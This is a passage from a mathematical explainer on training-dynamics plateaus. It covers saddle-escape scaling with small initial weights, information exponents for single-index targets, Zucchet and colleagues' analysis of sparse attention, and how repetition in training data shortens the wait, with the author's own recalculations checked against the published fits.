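for some constant c. A better match makes the first layer grow faster, and a larger first layer makes the match improve faster. Combining the two equations shows that M must be at least a constant times Y^(r/2). Putting this into the first equation and writing w for √Y gives a growth rate for w of at least a constant times Γ·w^(r−1), as in the chain. A separate estimate shows that no small layer can grow faster than a larger constant times the same expression. The escape time is therefore bounded from both sides.

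This also explains why r, rather than total depth, sets the exponent. The gradient for a small layer contains the gains of all the other layers. Each of the other r − 1 small layers contributes a factor of about ε, while each layer of ordinary size contributes a constant. By the time the small layers reach size ρ, the ordinary layers have moved by only about ρ², so the constant barely changes. The wait should therefore grow logarithmically with 1/ε in a twenty-layer network with two small layers, but in proportion to 1/ε² in a network of four small layers.

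The usual random initialisations, Xavier and He, give layers a gain of roughly one. Rawal and DeWeese make layers small by multiplying weight matrices initialised this way by ε. The law therefore describes networks deliberately started with small weights, and an ordinary start gives no reason to expect such long waits.

### What the signal strength measures

For inputs with several coordinates, the average product of target y and input x is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and the signal strength is its length:

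Γ = ‖E[yx]‖.

When the weights are near zero, a smooth activation function is almost a straight line, so the network is almost linear. It can respond only to the part of the target that varies in proportion to the inputs, which E[yx] measures. Anyone with the training set can compute Γ before training by multiplying each input by its target, averaging over the examples, and taking the length of the resulting vector.

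The contributions of different features add as vectors, so they can cancel. Suppose the target consists of two features, each contributing a vector of length 1. If the vectors point the same way, Γ is 2. At an angle of 120 degrees, Γ is 1. At 170 degrees, it is about 0.17, and the wait is more than eleven times as long as when the vectors point the same way, even though each vector still has length 1.

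Rawal and DeWeese checked this by rotating two equally strong features against each other, and the escape time grew in line with 1/Γ. They then compared Γ with four other summaries of signal strength on 18 conditions, fitting a constant on 17 and predicting the escape time for the one left out. Predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average. The three summaries that ignored the angles between features were off by 38 to 49%. The fourth, which included the angles but accounted less accurately for differences in input variance, was off by 10%.

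### Tests of the law

The main experiment covered r = 1 to 6, with 12 random initialisations per condition. For each r, Rawal and DeWeese set the constant multiplier using the escape time measured at the smallest starting scale. Their predictions for all the other scales agreed closely with the measured times. This tests how the wait changes with ε, but it doesn't show that the wait could be calculated in advance for a new network, since the constant has to come from a run of that kind of network.

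For r = 4, the results closely match the prediction. As the starting scale rose from 0.12 to 0.6 of the exit size, the predicted wait fell by a factor of about 38, while the constant that should have stayed fixed changed by less than 10% for tanh, GELU and SiLU. Most of that change came at the largest scale, where the small-weight approximation is least accurate.

Rawal and DeWeese also used inputs from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For four constructed targets, they set the constant from one measurement on MNIST and used it for every other condition, including all those on CIFAR-10. The 1/Γ law held across these conditions and, after a separate calibration, with the actual class labels as targets. Full-batch gradient descent and training on small random batches gave similar times. This is good evidence that the law holds for real inputs and finite steps, though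 the networks still had a single output and deliberately small layers.

The theorem covers only the first escape, under gradient flow with squared loss. It also assumes that the network's initial output matches the target slightly better than chance, which excludes starts like a = −b. Most importantly, Γ must be greater than zero.

### When the average product is zero

Γ can be zero even if the target depends entirely on the input. If y = x² and x is symmetrically distributed around zero, the average of yx is the average of x³, which is zero. There is then no first-order signal, so any escape must come from higher-order terms.

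*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses such targets for a single unit with N inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The target is f(z), where z is the input measured along one hidden direction. The function f is given, and the unit has to learn the direction. Training keeps the unit's weight vector at length one and uses each example only once. The overlap m between the weight vector and the hidden direction measures progress, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N.

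The average loss depends only on m. Its information exponent k is the power of m in the first term that is not constant when one expands the loss around m = 0. Near the start, therefore, the overlap grows on average as

dm/dt ∝ m^(k−1),

which is the depth equation with k in place of r. Here the small starting value comes from the number of inputs, even when the weights themselves are of ordinary size. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed falls into the same three classes, up to logarithmic factors:

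| Target f(z) | Information exponent | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| z, z³, ReLU | 1 | N |
| z², absolute value of z | 2 | N·ln N |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | N² |
| a target with exponent k ≥ 3 | k | N^(k−1) |

For k of 3 or more, the growth equation alone would give a wait of N^(k/2), but noise makes it longer. Each example pushes the overlap up or down at random, and over a long wait these pushes would swamp a starting overlap of 1/√N unless the steps are small. Smaller steps lengthen the wait, and balancing the two effects gives N^(k−1).

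The exponent k is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) that has a nonzero correlation with f. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another for normal inputs. For this kind of target, Γ is the size of f's correlation with z, so Γ is above zero exactly when k = 1. The target z³ has a strong linear part. Subtracting 3z removes it and raises the exponent to 3, which with 3,000 inputs increases the data needed from roughly thousands of examples to millions. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives a less obvious example, z²·exp(−z²), whose exponent is 4.

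Ben Arous and colleagues ran the case with 3,000 inputs. For z³ − 3z they used 90 million examples per run, nearly all of them before the overlap became noticeable. When they started the unit at an overlap of 0.5, it found the direction quickly, about as fast for z³ − 3z as for z².

Small starting weights and a missing linear signal can also combine to lengthen the wait. One example is a network with a single hidden unit, with incoming weight w, outgoing weight b and activation z + z², trained on the target y = x² − 1 with standard normal input x. The linear part of the activation is uncorrelated with the target, so the lowest-order term that reduces the loss is −2bw², which has three small factors even though the network has only two layers. Gradient flow on this term gives db/dt = 2w² and dw/dt = 4bw. Along the balanced path w = √2·b, this becomes db/dt = 4b², so b takes time (1/4)(1/ε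 − 1/ρ) to grow from ε to ρ. For small ε, this wait grows like 1/ε, whereas it would grow like log(1/ε) if the target had a linear part.

### Can training avoid the longer wait?

Adding hidden units does not by itself shorten the wait. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that the loss of a whole layer of units stays nearly constant for about (N/k)^(k−1) steps if the learning rate is small enough. The proof uses the correlation loss, which rewards the product of output and target and omits the penalty on the output's size. According to *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025), the information exponent remains the relevant measure for single-pass training with squared or cross-entropy loss.

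The data does contain the information, but in a form that such training does not use. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324, so a method that used the cube of the target would have a linear signal from the start. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the target can produce. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that this exponent is 1 or 2 for every polynomial target, and shows that the gradient of plain training misses the signal because it contains y only to the first power.

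Taking two gradient steps on the same examples introduces higher powers of y. The first step, with learning rate η, shifts the unit's response to an example by an amount proportional to ηN·y. The gradient in the second step depends on that shifted response, so it contains terms in y², y³ and so on, with factors of ηN, (ηN)² and so on. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that the generative exponent sets the number of examples needed if η is large enough, but that if η is too small, the extra terms are negligible and the information exponent sets it instead. They found a similar transition without reusing data, by updating the outgoing weights with a much larger learning rate than the incoming ones.

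Gradient flow may be misleading here. It uses the whole dataset at every moment, but its steps are infinitely small, and Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best known upper bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. Finite steps changed the wait little in Rawal and DeWeese's experiments when Γ was above zero, but they can change the power of N when Γ is zero.

With a fixed training set, the amount of data also matters. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), symmetric targets such as z² become learnable only when the number of examples per input passes a threshold, while other targets have no such threshold. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects a threshold of this kind to the curvature of the loss. A large network learns nothing about the hard directions of its target in a fixed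 number of gradient steps. But if the training set is above the threshold, the Hessian after those steps has negative eigenvalues that stand apart from the rest, and their eigenvectors point partly along the hard directions. Below the threshold, the loss surface lacks these downhill directions at that stage of training.

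## How did Zucchet and colleagues calculate the wait for sparse attention?

*How does data shape learning?* (Zucchet, 2025) describes two main abilities that a language model needs to recall a fact. It must pick the relevant information out of its context and then turn that information into the answer. Sparse attention, which puts nearly all the attention weight on one or a few tokens, picks out the information, and the model weights that process its output produce the answer. Zucchet and colleagues designed a task and a model small enough that they could calculate how long gradient descent takes to learn both abilities together.

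### The task and the model

Each input is a sequence of T tokens, x_1 to x_T. A token is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its squared length averages 1 whatever the value of d. The correct output depends only on the last token:

y* = W*·x_T,

where W* is a fixed d × d matrix. The other T − 1 tokens are noise.

This task is a simpler version of single-location regression, which Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. There, the position of the relevant token changes from one sequence to the next, and the model has to recognise the token by its nonzero average along a hidden direction. They proved that if every position is equally likely, the best linear predictor does no better on very long sequences than always answering zero. They also note that ordinary linear regression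 solves the task if the position is fixed. Zucchet and colleagues always put the relevant token last, so the task itself doesn't require attention, but their model needs it because it applies the same matrix to every token and can single out the last one only by attending to it.

The model is one simplified attention layer:

y = W·(α_1·x_1 + … + α_T·x_T).

The attention weights α_1 to α_T are the softmax of T trainable scores, a_1 to a_T, and W is a trainable d × d matrix. In a real Transformer, the layer computes each score from the tokens, but here each position has a single score that is the same for every input. The loss is half the squared distance between y and y*, averaged over all possible inputs.

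### From thousands of weights to two

With T = 4096 and d = 64, the model has 8,192 trainable numbers. Zucchet and colleagues reduced them to two by assuming that training follows gradient flow on the average loss, that all scores and all entries of W start at zero, and that each column of W* has length 1. They also assumed that T and d are large.

By the symmetry argument, the scores of the irrelevant positions stay equal, so only the score advantage of the relevant token, Δa = a_T − a_1, affects the output. The attention on the relevant token is

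α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)·exp(−Δa)),

which starts at 1/T.

Because the matrix W starts at zero, its gradient always points along W*, so W stays a multiple of W* throughout training and can be described by a single number, w. Zucchet and colleagues write W = w·W*/√d, where √d is the size of W* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The number w measures progress in learning the map, starting at 0 and equalling √d when W = W*.

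The loss now has two parts, because the tokens are independent and their cross terms average to zero:

L = ½·[(1 − αw/√d)² + (1 − α)²w²/(d(T − 1))].

The first part is the error in handling the relevant token, and the second is the noise that leaks in from the other tokens. At the start the loss is ½. Differentiating it gives the two reduced equations:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

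dΔa/dt = α(1 − α)·[w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

In both equations, the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise. The noise term slows the growth of the map W, since a larger W amplifies the noise. But it speeds the shift of attention to the relevant token, since that shift reduces the noise.

The reduced loss also shows why the map alone cannot end the plateau. If attention stays uniform, the best possible w lowers the loss by a fraction of only 1/T, or 0.02% for T = 4096, so almost all of the improvement depends on attention becoming less uniform.

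### How the map and attention speed each other up

At the start, w = 0, so the map sends every token to zero. Attending to a different token would therefore not change the output, and dΔa/dt = 0. The map moves first because it still receives a signal from the relevant token, which makes up 1/T of the average that the layer passes on. The first equation gives the map's initial rate as dw/dt = 1/(√d·T), which is small but not zero.

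Once w is above zero, extra attention on the relevant token lowers the loss, and Δa begins to rise. As attention increases and the map improves, each strengthens the signal for the other. The two weights a and b in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues reinforce each other in the same way, but both start small, with neither ahead of the other.

Marion and colleagues saw the same order in their version of the task. In simulations with 10 tokens of dimension 400, the weights that read the answer from the relevant token aligned with the correct direction much faster than the weights that locate the token. Their layer replaced softmax with a function that is applied to each token separately, so the order does not depend on softmax.

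A related analysis suggests that the feedback can make attention sparse even when the task does not require it. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a trainable matrix multiplied by the softmax of trainable scores. All scores start equal, and each position has its own column in the matrix, which starts at random. They proved that, with a logistic loss, attention ends up entirely on the position whose column agreed best with the target direction at the start, even though many solutions with spread-out attention would fit the target. They attribute this to training the scores and the matrix together. In the single-location task, the data determine which token ends up with the attention, so the only open question is how long that takes.

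Zucchet and colleagues found that after the loss has dropped, w stays close to the best value for the current level of attention, α. While α is a little below 1, that value is a little above √d, because a larger map makes up for the missing attention. As α approaches 1, w falls back to √d. The score advantage Δa keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because softmax reaches a weight of exactly 1 only at an infinite score. The loss surface curves most sharply in the middle of the transition, which limits the step size that ordinary gradient descent can use there.

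### The linearised escape time

To estimate the length of the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues simplified the equations near the start. They also allowed the relevant token to occur B times in each sequence, always at the same positions, so that its copies together receive a share B/T of the initial attention. While w and Δa are small and B is much smaller than T, the equations become

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa)

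dΔa/dt = λw

with λ = B/(√d·T).

The Hessian at the start has eigenvalues λ and −λ, so λ is the escape rate. In the downhill direction, w and Δa grow equally.

λ equals the signal strength Γ measured at the output of uniform attention, where the layer passes on the plain average of the tokens. The average product of the target with this input is the matrix (B/T)·W*/d. Since W* has size √d, the product has size B/(√d·T), which is λ. A longer context lowers λ by diluting the relevant token. A higher dimension lowers it by spreading the same squared length of token over more directions, so the map has more to learn from a weaker signal in each.

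Starting from w = 0 and Δa = 0, the solution is

w = sinh(λt)

Δa = cosh(λt) − 1

where sinh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/2 and cosh(z) = (exp(z) + exp(−z))/2. At first w grows like λt and Δa only like (λt)²/2, so the map leads. Later both grow like exp(λt)/2.

To the same accuracy, the loss is ½ − λw(1 + Δa). Inserting the solution gives

L = ½·(1 − λ·sinh(2λt)).

The loss has fallen by a fraction δ when λ·sinh(2λt) = δ. Solving for t gives the escape time:

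t_esc = (1/2λ)·arcsinh(δ/λ).

For large x, arcsinh(x) is close to ln(2x), so for long contexts

t_esc ≈ (√d·T/2B)·ln(2δ·√d·T/B).

The 2 inside this formula's logarithm appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main text. Apart from the logarithm, the wait is proportional to the context length and to the square root of the dimension.

### What the simulations found

Zucchet and colleagues then simulated the toy model and measured how long the loss took to fall to a fifth of its starting value, which corresponds to δ = 0.8. They first varied T from 256 to 4096 along with d, keeping B = 1. A power law described the plateau lengths almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). They then fixed T at 4096 and varied B and d. The resulting fit, again with an R² of 0.999, was

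plateau length = 1.51·T^0.99·B^−0.99·d^0.49.

The exponents of T and B match exactly because the fitted formula contained only the ratio T/B. T did not vary in this second set of runs, so the evidence that the wait grows in proportion to T comes from the first set.

These results are for gradient flow starting from zero. Zucchet and colleagues also trained the full model by stochastic gradient descent, with T = d = 256, batches of 32 sequences and a learning rate of 1. They drew both W* and the starting W at random, and ran the experiment with five seeds. The reduced equations matched the loss, the attention and w quite accurately, even though this test relaxed most of the assumptions.

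A random starting W is a more serious departure than it may seem, because most of it is unrelated to W*. Zucchet and colleagues leave out the unrelated part because, they argue, it decays quickly. But under uniform attention, their gradient shrinks it at a rate of 1/(d·T), which is √d times slower than the escape rate, so most of it must survive the plateau. It still has little influence on the scores in that period, because while attention is nearly uniform, every token adds about the same amount of this noise, and moving attention from one token to another does not reduce it.

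### Solving the equations without linearising them

The simulations support the scaling with T and d, but the power law fitted to them contains no logarithm, and the fit left the overall constant free. The following calculation therefore tests whether the linearised formula predicts the actual length of the wait. It is not in the paper and uses only the paper's two reduced equations.

When T and d are large, the noise terms matter little during the wait, and αw remains much smaller than √d. The attention on each copy of the relevant token is close to exp(Δa)/T. The reduced equations then become

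dw/dt = λ·exp(Δa)

dΔa/dt = λw·exp(Δa)

The linearised equations replace exp(Δa) by 1 + Δa in the first line and by 1 in the second. Neither replacement is necessary, because the equations have an exact solution. Dividing the second by the first gives dΔa/dw = w, and since both variables start at zero,

Δa = w²/2.

The first equation is now dw/dt = λ·exp(w²/2), so the time at which the map reaches a given w is

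t = (1/λ)·∫ exp(−s²/2) ds, with s running from 0 to w.

The integral is the area under one side of a bell curve. It never exceeds √(π/2), or about 1.25, however large w becomes. In these equations, w and Δa therefore become infinite after a finite time:

t_esc ≈ √(π/2)/λ ≈ 1.25·√d·T/B.

In the full model, growth stops when attention on the relevant token is no longer small, but by then almost all of the wait is over.

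For T = 4096, d = 64 and B = 1, 1/λ is 32,768 and the three estimates are:

| Method | Time until the loss has fallen by 80% |
|---|---|
| Power law fitted to the simulations | about 44,000 |
| Equations solved without linearising | about 41,000 |
| Linearised formula with δ = 0.8 | about 178,000 |

The linearised formula is too high by a factor of four. The other calculation has no adjustable constant and comes within 6% of the fit. Including the noise term to first order changes its constant from 1.25 to 1.25 + 0.21/√d, which brings the estimate to about 42,000. This correction shrinks as d grows, so the fitted power of d should be slightly below ½, as it was.

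The fitted exponents are also evidence against the logarithm. Around these values of T and d, the logarithm would make the wait grow roughly as T^1.09·d^0.55, but the fit gives T^0.99·d^0.49.

The linearised solution fails because attention soon grows faster than exponentially. The next table follows the same example, with time in units of 1/λ:

| Time | w | Δa | Δa if linearised | Attention on the relevant token | Fall in loss |
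|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 0.81 | 0.19% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 3.01 | 4.52 | 0.89 | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Up to a time of 0.5, the two versions of Δa nearly agree. By 1.25, the score advantage is five times its value in the linearised solution and attention has grown about ninetyfold, but the loss has fallen by less than 2%. Most of the remaining fall takes a few hundred more units of time, or less than 1% of the wait. The loss therefore drops more abruptly than it did in the escape from the two-weight saddle in the first section, where half of the fall took the last 4% of the wait.

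The linearised formula is much more accurate for the first signs of progress. For a fall of one part in ten thousand, it gives a time of about 31,000, compared with about 28,000 from the fuller calculation. For a fall of 80%, it assumes exponential growth long after that has stopped describing the model. At its predicted escape time, w would be about 114, whereas the correct map has w = 8.

The result resembles the shortest wait in Rawal and DeWeese's law, which is of order 1/Γ and occurs when only one factor of the network starts small. Their theorem does not cover attention, but in this model too, only the map starts at zero. Attention starts at 1/T and lets some signal through from the first step, so the map can begin to change before attention grows.

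### Is there a saddle at all?

The gradient of the reduced loss is never zero at finite values of w and Δa, so the toy model has no saddle. To see this for B = 1, suppose that dw/dt = 0. Then w cannot be zero, because at w = 0 the first equation gives dw/dt = α/√d, which is positive. Setting the first equation to zero also gives

√d − αw = (1 − α)²w/(α(T − 1)).

Putting this into the second equation leaves

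dΔa/dt = (1 − α)²w²/(d(T − 1)).

This is positive whenever Δa is finite, since α is then below 1. Whenever w stops, Δa is still increasing. The full model, with all T scores and the whole matrix W, has no stationary point either. Once W is the best matrix for the current scores, the loss is

½·(1 − exp(2a_T)/(exp(2a_1) + … + exp(2a_T))),

and raising a_T always lowers it.

The linearised equations have a stationary point at w = 0 and Δa = −1. It is a saddle, and the linearised solution moves away from it as the first section describes. But the saddle exists only because the linear approximation is inaccurate that far from the start. In the full equations, dw/dt at that point is still about 37% of its initial value.

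In the basic escape law, the logarithm is large because the starting distance is tiny. Here the distance to the supposed saddle is 1, whatever the values of T and d. The linearised formula's logarithm is large instead because the formula extends exponential growth to very large values of w and Δa.

When a model starts close to a true saddle, the wait includes a logarithm of the starting size. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, proved that for a start at a distance ε from a critical point with a downhill direction, the linearised equations remain accurate for a time of order ln(1/ε). They applied this to a one-layer Transformer in which every weight starts at a size of about ε and the attention scores come from the product of two trainable matrices, the query and key matrices. The embedding and output matrices grow first, while the query and key matrices stay near their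 starting size. Training then approaches a second critical point, a saddle from which attention grows exponentially. Zucchet and colleagues removed the logarithm by letting their model learn the scores directly.

The attention model can start with W at zero and the wait is still 1.25/λ, whereas the two-weight network never leaves a start at exactly zero. Starting w at a small value w0 instead shortens the wait by about w0/λ, or lengthens it if w0 is negative. A random matrix with entries of variance 1/d typically gives a w0 of about 1/√d, with either sign, which for d = 256 changes the wait by about 5%. The starting attention has a much larger effect, because doubling the initial attention on the relevant token doubles both growth rates and so halves the wait.

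Much of the original account does not depend on the saddle. The start has a small gradient and a direction of negative curvature, the map begins to learn before attention does, and the feedback between them produces a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. The wait still grows in proportion to √d·T. "Saddle escape" fairly describes the linearised model and the first part of the wait, but the exponential in the softmax causes the abrupt end.

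### Several copies of the relevant token

The predicted effect of B needs one more check. Zucchet and colleagues describe repetition within a sequence as equivalent to dividing the sequence's length by B. Both the linearised formula and the 1.25/λ estimate have this property because they come from the reduced loss, which treats Δa as a single trainable number shared by all B copies.

In the model as defined, however, each position has its own score. The gradient for the shared number is the sum of B equal contributions, but each separate score receives only one of them. The map still learns B times faster at the start, while the equation for attention loses its factor of B:

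dΔa/dt = (λ/B)·w·exp(Δa).

Repeating the calculation gives Δa = w²/(2B) and a wait of

t_esc ≈ 1.25·√d·T/√B.

Four copies would then halve the wait, whereas the reduced equations predict that they would cut it to a quarter. The two versions agree for B = 1. The simulated fit has an exponent of −0.99, which matches the version with a shared score, as expected if the simulations followed the reduced loss.

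A real attention layer is closer to the shared version, because it computes the scores of all tokens from the same query and key weights. The contributions of every copy of the relevant token to the gradient of those weights therefore add up.

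## Why does repeating data shorten the wait?

Zucchet and colleagues use the Harry Potter books to distinguish two kinds of repetition in training text. In-context repetition occurs when "Harry Potter" appears many times within one chapter. It puts more of the initial attention on relevant tokens. Cross-sample repetition occurs when some names appear more often across the whole series, as "Harry Potter" does far more than "Sirius Black". It gives the model one part of the task that it can learn early.

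### Several copies in one sequence

If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence of T tokens and all the copies share one attention score, T/B replaces T in the formula for the wait. Four copies in a sequence of 4,096 tokens therefore give about the same wait as a single copy in 1,024 tokens.

In the toy model, this gain applies only to sequences that contain the repeats. The model learns to attend to fixed positions, so after training with four copies of the relevant token, it spreads its attention over four positions. If only one of those positions held the token, about three quarters of the attention would fall on noise. Zucchet and colleagues therefore measured these plateaus on test sequences with the same B as in training.

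### One token that recurs across sequences

In the model of cross-sample repetition, one fixed token of length 1 replaces the relevant token in a fraction p of the sequences. The correct output is still W* times the relevant token, so the rule to learn does not change. But the mean squared size of the relevant tokens is now p + (1 − p)/d along the fixed token's direction and only (1 − p)/d along each of the others. For d = 64 and p = 0.1, these are 0.114 and 0.014, so the map W initially learns the repeated direction about eight times as fast as any other.

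One number can no longer describe the map. Let v be its progress along the repeated direction and w its combined progress along all the others. With the score advantage Δa, the model has three variables. For large T and d, the equations near the start are

dv/dt = (p/T)·(1 + Δa)

dw/dt = ((1 − p)/(√d·T))·(1 + Δa)

dΔa/dt = (p/T)·v + ((1 − p)/(√d·T))·w

Differentiating the third equation and inserting the other two gives

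d²Δa/dt² = λ²·(1 + Δa), with λ² = p²/T² + (1 − p)²/(d·T²).

Attention therefore grows at the escape rate λ, and the wait scales as

1/λ = √d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

The denominator √(p²d + (1 − p)²) is the factor by which repetition shortens the wait:

| Repetition probability p | Speed-up for d = 64 | Speed-up for d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 16 |

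Repetition begins to matter when p is around 1/√d, where the repeated direction contributes about as much to λ as all the other directions combined. When p is well above that, the wait is close to T/p and barely depends on the dimension.

The repeated token also helps the model learn about other tokens, because they all share the same attention. As v grows, attending to the relevant position lowers the loss on sequences with the fixed token, so attention moves there. This strengthens the signal for every other direction. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed the benefit on test data without the fixed token. The formula raised to the power 1.02 fitted the measured plateaus with an R² of 0.992. T was 4,096 throughout, so the fit supports the dependence on p and d but doesn't test the dependence on T.

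The fitted constant is harder to trust. At p = 0, this experiment is the same as the one without repetition, but for d = 64 the new fit gives a plateau of about 87,000 units of time, compared with 44,000 from the earlier fit.

The formula also treats the repeated direction's share as p, leaving out the (1 − p)/d that ordinary sequences contribute. Including that term changes the speed-up to √(1 + p²(d − 1)), which for d = 64 is 1.28 at p = 0.1 and 4.09 at p = 0.5. The added term also fixes an error at very small p, where the published formula predicts that repetition slightly lengthens the wait.

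The same calculation works for any distribution of the relevant token, though the paper does not take it this far. If q_i is the token's mean squared size along direction i, the escape rate is

λ = √(q_1² + … + q_d²)/T.

The q's add up to 1 because the token's squared length averages 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the q's are equal, so balanced data gives the longest wait and any imbalance shortens it.

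After the plateau, repetition slows learning along the non-repeated directions. Once attention is almost entirely on the relevant token, the error along each of these directions shrinks at a rate of (1 − p)/d. With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the error takes 128 units of time to fall by a factor of e, compared with 64 without repetition. This delay is small next to the roughly 30,000 units that repetition cuts from the plateau, but it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

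### Faster learning and shortcuts

Zucchet and colleagues also tested repetition on associative recall, where a small Transformer reads a list of key-value pairs and must give the value for a queried key. In-context repetition made the queried key appear B times on average, with B up to 8. Cross-sample repetition drew the query from a favoured pair of tokens with probability p, up to 0.8. On test data without repetition, the ability appeared up to about four times sooner with in-context repetition and about twice as soon with cross-sample repetition. The benefit of in-context repetition thus carried over to sequences without it, which did not happen in the toy model.

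Too much repetition hurt performance on the test data, even though repetition always sped up learning on the training data. If the queried key appears two or more times in the list, the model can answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value, without matching keys. This shortcut fails when every key appears once. In runs with a lot of repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this late rise to the few training sequences without repeats, on which matching keys still lowers the loss. Their escape formula predicts how fast the training loss falls, so it cannot predict when the model will learn the shortcut instead of matching keys.

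Chan, Santoro and colleagues had guarded against this shortcut in an earlier paper, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained models on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth image appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label would not work.

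They then tested the models on characters absent from training, with labels the models could learn only from the context. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on this test, but were worse at recalling the labels of familiar characters when the context didn't help.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that burstiness helps because the attention circuit that copies from context forms earlier. The experiment cannot isolate that effect, because burstiness also changes which strategy works best. The model can copy the answer from a bursty sequence, but on other sequences it mostly has to remember the label from training.

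Chan and colleagues also found that more repetition does not always improve in-context learning. When they raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, each character appeared less often in the training set, and in-context learning improved. Frequent characters are easier to memorise, so the model can rely less on the context.

### Learning facts about people

The most detailed study of cross-sample repetition in a language model, *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), appeared shortly before the theory. The researchers trained Transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Every biography stated the attributes in random order, using sentence templates. For each person, the researchers held back 5 of the 25 templates per attribute for testing, so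 a model could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

Their standard model had 8 layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters. It trained for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or about 32 biographies per person in a population of 64,000. They compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss achievable using only how common each attribute value is, with no information about individuals.

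The model quickly reached this baseline, then plateaued before it began to link names to attributes. Across populations from 4,000 to 256,000 people, the plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. The same three phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

To test whether attention caused the delay, the researchers saved copies of a reference model at several points in its training. They then trained a new model from the same starting weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those a saved copy produced on the same text. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. The new model still had to learn all the facts, so this is strong evidence that poor attention was holding back the rest of the model.

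Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, the model attended mainly to words that revealed the type of attribute, which helped it guess a common birthplace but not a particular person's. Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau. But the phases also appeared when recurrent layers replaced attention, so other ways of moving information between tokens can cause a similar delay.

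#### Over-represented individuals

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues then made some people more common than others. They ranked the population and sampled the person at rank i with probability proportional to 1/i^z, so everyone is equally common when z is 0, and larger values skew the distribution more. The plateau was shortest for z between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At higher values it grew longer, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people. Oversampling a fixed group of "celebrities" gave similar benefits.

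The toy model predicts only part of this. If each person corresponds to a separate direction, q_i is the probability of sampling person i. For 64,000 people, the general formula predicts a wait about 5 times shorter at z = 0.7 and 28 times shorter at z = 1. The model has no best value of z because it leaves out overfitting. It also predicts that the wait with equal frequencies grows as the square root of the number of people, but the observed wait grew almost in proportion to that number. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues suggest a statistical reason for the steeper growth: a model must see several biographies of the same person to discover that the attributes belong to that person.

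Skewed data slows learning after the plateau, because people who appear rarely in the data take longest to learn and count as much as anyone else in the final score. The best distribution is therefore more skewed when there are fewer training steps or more people, since the plateau then takes up more of the run.

A changing distribution can avoid much of this trade-off. In the "warm-up" schedule, the model trained first on a subset of people and then on everyone with equal frequency. With 128,000 people, it reached 94.92% accuracy. The best warm-up phases were long and covered many people, so the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout to check whether the gain came simply from having fewer people to learn. That model reached 97.72% on those people, which corresponds to 63.26% of the full population, so the warm-up model had learned much more than the subset. Most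 of these comparisons used a single random seed, although the five-seed runs of the main experiment had varied little.

Fine-tuning experiments help explain why a warm-up works. Training a finished model on new people left its attention patterns stable, but its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. The same forgetting occurred in a small network without attention, which suggests that it happens in the feed-forward layers that store the facts. A model can thus reuse attention patterns learned on one group for another, but it needs continued training on the facts to retain them. The model had also begun to give overconfident wrong answers about unfamiliar people as soon as it learned anything about familiar ones, and it had to unlearn these answers before it could learn the new facts.

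### Repeating random examples

Repetition can help even when the repeated examples have nothing special in common. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained Transformers to multiply two numbers up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model saw 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied:

| Distinct examples | Average accuracy |
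|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 5.4% |
| New examples throughout | 3.0% |

A model that always answers zero gets 3% accuracy. Models trained on 10 million distinct examples or fewer overfitted. Learning on this task came in sudden steps separated by plateaus, so a low average partly reflects how few runs had left a plateau before training ended. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of the 19 models with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none of the models that saw only new examples did.

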